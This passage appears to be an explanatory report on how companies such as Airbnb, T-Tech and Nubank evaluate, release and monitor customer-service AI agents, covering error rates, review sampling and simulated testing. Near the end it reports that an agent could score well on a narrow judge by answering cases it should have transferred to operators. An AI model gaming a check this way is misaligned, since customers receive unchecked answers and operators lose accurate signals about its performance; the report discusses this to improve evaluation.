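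After retraining on the operators' live labels, the system found 71% of relevant documents, up from 63%, and its score for correct answers rose from 0.851 to 0.882. Labels people made afterwards in spreadsheets and other tools gave smaller gains, to 67% and 0.868. The comparison somewhat favours the live labels, because the test cases came from them too. The clearer benefit is speed, since Airbnb now updates its models in weeks instead of three months.

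In a separate trial with about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of operators' notes on missing knowledge when the operators wrote them during the conversation, and with 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. The delay made little difference for the other labels. An operator who has just failed to find a rule knows exactly what is missing, but may not remember it later.

Airbnb's results also show the danger of training on preferences alone, since operators may like answers that they wouldn't send to a customer. Training only on answers that operators had rated clearly better raised the system's helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but it cited the right documents less often. When Zhao and colleagues also required that the operator had used the answer, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, and citations improved.

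### Deciding whether to release

Before any live test, domain specialists at T-Tech read a candidate agent's responses in 20 conversations to look for erratic or harmful behaviour. The company then ran a nine-day trial in which it randomly assigned 19,118 customers to the old bot or one of four new agents. Assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three agents that T-Tech had trained itself.

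| Agent | Closed without an operator | Critical errors found by assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Trained to match operators' style | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Trained with the ten checks | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The first and last agents differed little in automation, but the assessors found critical errors in about 25 of the first agent's 800 conversations and about seven of the last agent's, a gap too large to put down to chance. The improvement can't all be attributed to the ten checks, because the two agents learned by different methods.

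All three agents met T-Tech's requirement that fewer than 5% of reviewed segments contain critical errors, so the error rates were more useful for choosing between agents than for deciding whether each could be released. Stoianov and colleagues don't explain why they chose 5%, which would allow critical errors in nearly 500 of every 10,000 segments.

They don't publish their definition of a critical error either. The assessors apply a written list of criteria to the conversation and the customer's records, but an outsider can't tell whether, for example, a wrong payment date counts as critical. Under the three-of-five rule, the rate also excludes any error that only one or two assessors noticed. Another company should not compare its critical-error rate with T-Tech's.

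The chosen agent then replaced the old bot for a random 45% of customers for eight days, while another 45% kept the bot. Operators spent 30% less time per customer in the agent's group. In a sample of 747 interactions, assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's and 25.9% of the bot's. Customers' ratings did not reflect this improvement. They averaged 4.38 for the agent and 4.45 for the bot, a difference that could be due to chance, and customers rated only about one conversation in ten.

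A separate review of 722 of the agent's segments found a critical-error rate of 0.7%, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. A company should compare the top of that interval, not just the rate, with its limit for critical errors. If experts read 50 conversations and find no critical errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, so the review doesn't show that the agent meets a 5% limit.

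This is the fullest published account of expert comments leading to a released customer-service agent, but the agent covers only one referral programme in one language, and its tools are read-only. An agent that cancels contracts or pays refunds can do harm that T-Tech's reviewers never had to look for. Engineers did not read the same 674 answers. They might have written many of the same checks, though knowing when the company must withhold the amount of a bonus probably takes more experience of the service.

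Nubank relies more on automated judges and customer ratings to decide what to release. It first gives a new version 1% of its traffic, and monitors satisfaction, automation, errors and transfers to operators before giving it more. Satisfaction is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. Across 11 versions of the card-delivery agent, those with fewer failures on the automated checks had higher satisfaction. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the first version's and satisfaction about 37 points higher.

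This is good evidence that Nubank's checks measure something customers care about, but weaker evidence that the answers were right, because a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can also improve the score by sending difficult customers to operators. A release to 1% of customers would be a good time to add expert review. At a company with 10,000 conversations a week, only about 100 would come from the new version, so experts could read them all.

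Nubank now tests new agent versions on simulated customers before real customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes running the current agent and the candidate under the same simulated conditions, with invented tool results, and comparing them by a criterion fixed in advance. If the developers add a new judge, it must also score the current agent, because otherwise a stricter judge could make a better candidate look worse. The developers must also report separately how well the new judge matches human labels.

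The simulations let Nubank try many more models and instructions than it could have tested on customers. It chose one model after more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live test, that model raised the share of cases closed without a request for an operator by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. But for the first versions of the card-management agent, the judge checked only for unnecessary transfers to an operator, so an agent could score well by answering cases it should have transferred. Before a release, experts should therefore read some of the conversations that the old version would have transferred and the new one kept.

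### After release

T-Tech's figures stayed steady after the release. Over four full weeks in September and October 2026, average satisfaction was between 4.08 and 4.10, and the agent closed 84% to 88% of conversations without an operator. T-Tech recorded no operational incidents, and replies arrived within its time limit.

During roughly the same period, assessors found errors in 1,644 of the 13,615 consultations they reviewed, or 12.07%. This figure counts errors of every severity, so it isn't a rate of serious harm. It is higher than the 9.3% from the live test, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agent got worse, because the mix of questions and the way T-Tech chose conversations for review may have changed. Neither the satisfaction scores nor the incident log would have led anyone to look for those 1,644 consultations.

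The company can sort these errors by cause, as it did the first ones. If many come from one new promotion, correcting a single page may fix them. If they are scattered across subjects and the agent had the right evidence each time, another round of training is more likely to help.

A company should also decide before the release which failures will lead it to restrict or withdraw the agent, because managers may be reluctant to withdraw one that saves operators' time. For example, it might send a subject back to operators after one confirmed privacy breach or three critical errors in a week's sample. The person who applies the rule should not have a bonus that depends on the automation rate.
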